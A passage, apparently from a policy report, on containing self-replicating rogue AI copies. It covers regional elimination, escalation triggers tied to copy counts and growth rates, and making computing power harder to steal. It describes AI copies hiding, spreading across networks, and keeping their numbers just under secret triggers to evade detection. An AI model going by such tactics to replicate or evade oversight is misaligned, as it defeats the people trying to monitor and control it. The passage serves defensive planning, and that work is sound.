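The benefit depends on how often copies return. In the earlier example of a refuge that sends out one copy a day, a new lineage takes hold about every 11 days. If border controls stop 99% of arrivals, a new lineage takes hold only once every three years, and local teams might be able to deal with each outbreak. Data cross borders much more easily than screwworm flies cross a rainforest, so a small, isolated network is a more realistic region to protect than a whole country.

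Regional elimination also requires permanent effort. Barrett and Hoel's case against permanent high control does not apply if a refuge abroad makes eradication impossible, so a country may reasonably pay every year to keep its most important systems free of copies. Doing so protects the country from local attacks, but not from a pathogen designed with help from copies elsewhere.

#### Containment with preset triggers

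Under this policy, defenders hold the population down and decide in advance what would make them escalate. Triggers might include a certain number of copies, a faster growth rate, or the discovery of a copy inside a power company's control system. Gruetzemacher bases his series of escalating measures on nuclear strategy, and more senior officials authorise the more drastic ones.

Defenders who wait for a trigger before attacking must set it low enough to leave time to act. Suppose the population doubles every five days, a campaign takes 20 days to organise and it can succeed only against fewer than 100,000 copies. Defenders would have to start organising by the time there were 6,250 copies. If they could find only one copy in ten, they would have to set the trigger at 625 detected copies. If the population doubled every 1.6 days, they would have to start at about 17 copies, which they might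 never notice, so early removal is the better policy against such fast growth.

Deciding in advance when to act makes it harder for governments to postpone action on the grounds that there has been little visible harm so far. It also limits overreaction, since officials have to show that the population has crossed an agreed threshold. But a false alarm could set off a disastrous response, so Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure. He might make an exception for extreme cases where an AI has already damaged people's ability to respond.

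Some triggers for escalation should stay secret, because an AI that knew them could keep its numbers just low enough to avoid setting them off. That restraint would still reduce the harm if harm rose with the number of copies, but it would help little if a few copies could cause the catastrophe.

#### Making computing power harder to steal or buy

Patching devices, protecting login details and checking who rents servers would slow copying and reduce the population's maximum size. These measures also work against new populations.

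Suppose such measures cost 1 in the campaign example and halve both risks, to 5% with tolerance and 6% after a failed campaign. They gain 5 for a cost of 1, a much better return than the campaign's. Once they are in place, a campaign with a 60% chance of success would gain only 2.6, less than its cost of 4. But if the same measures also left copies fewer places to hide and raised the chance of success to 90%, the campaign would gain 4.4 and be worthwhile again. Defenders should therefore recalculate after each improvement in security, because it can either strengthen or weaken the case for attack.

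Stricter access to computing power has drawbacks too. Identity checks reduce privacy and make it harder for people without official documents to rent a server, while criminals can get around them with stolen identities. Device owners may refuse to replace a television box that still works. Governments could start by checking only customers who rent enough processors to run a large model. This would affect fewer people, but it would miss small models running on household devices.
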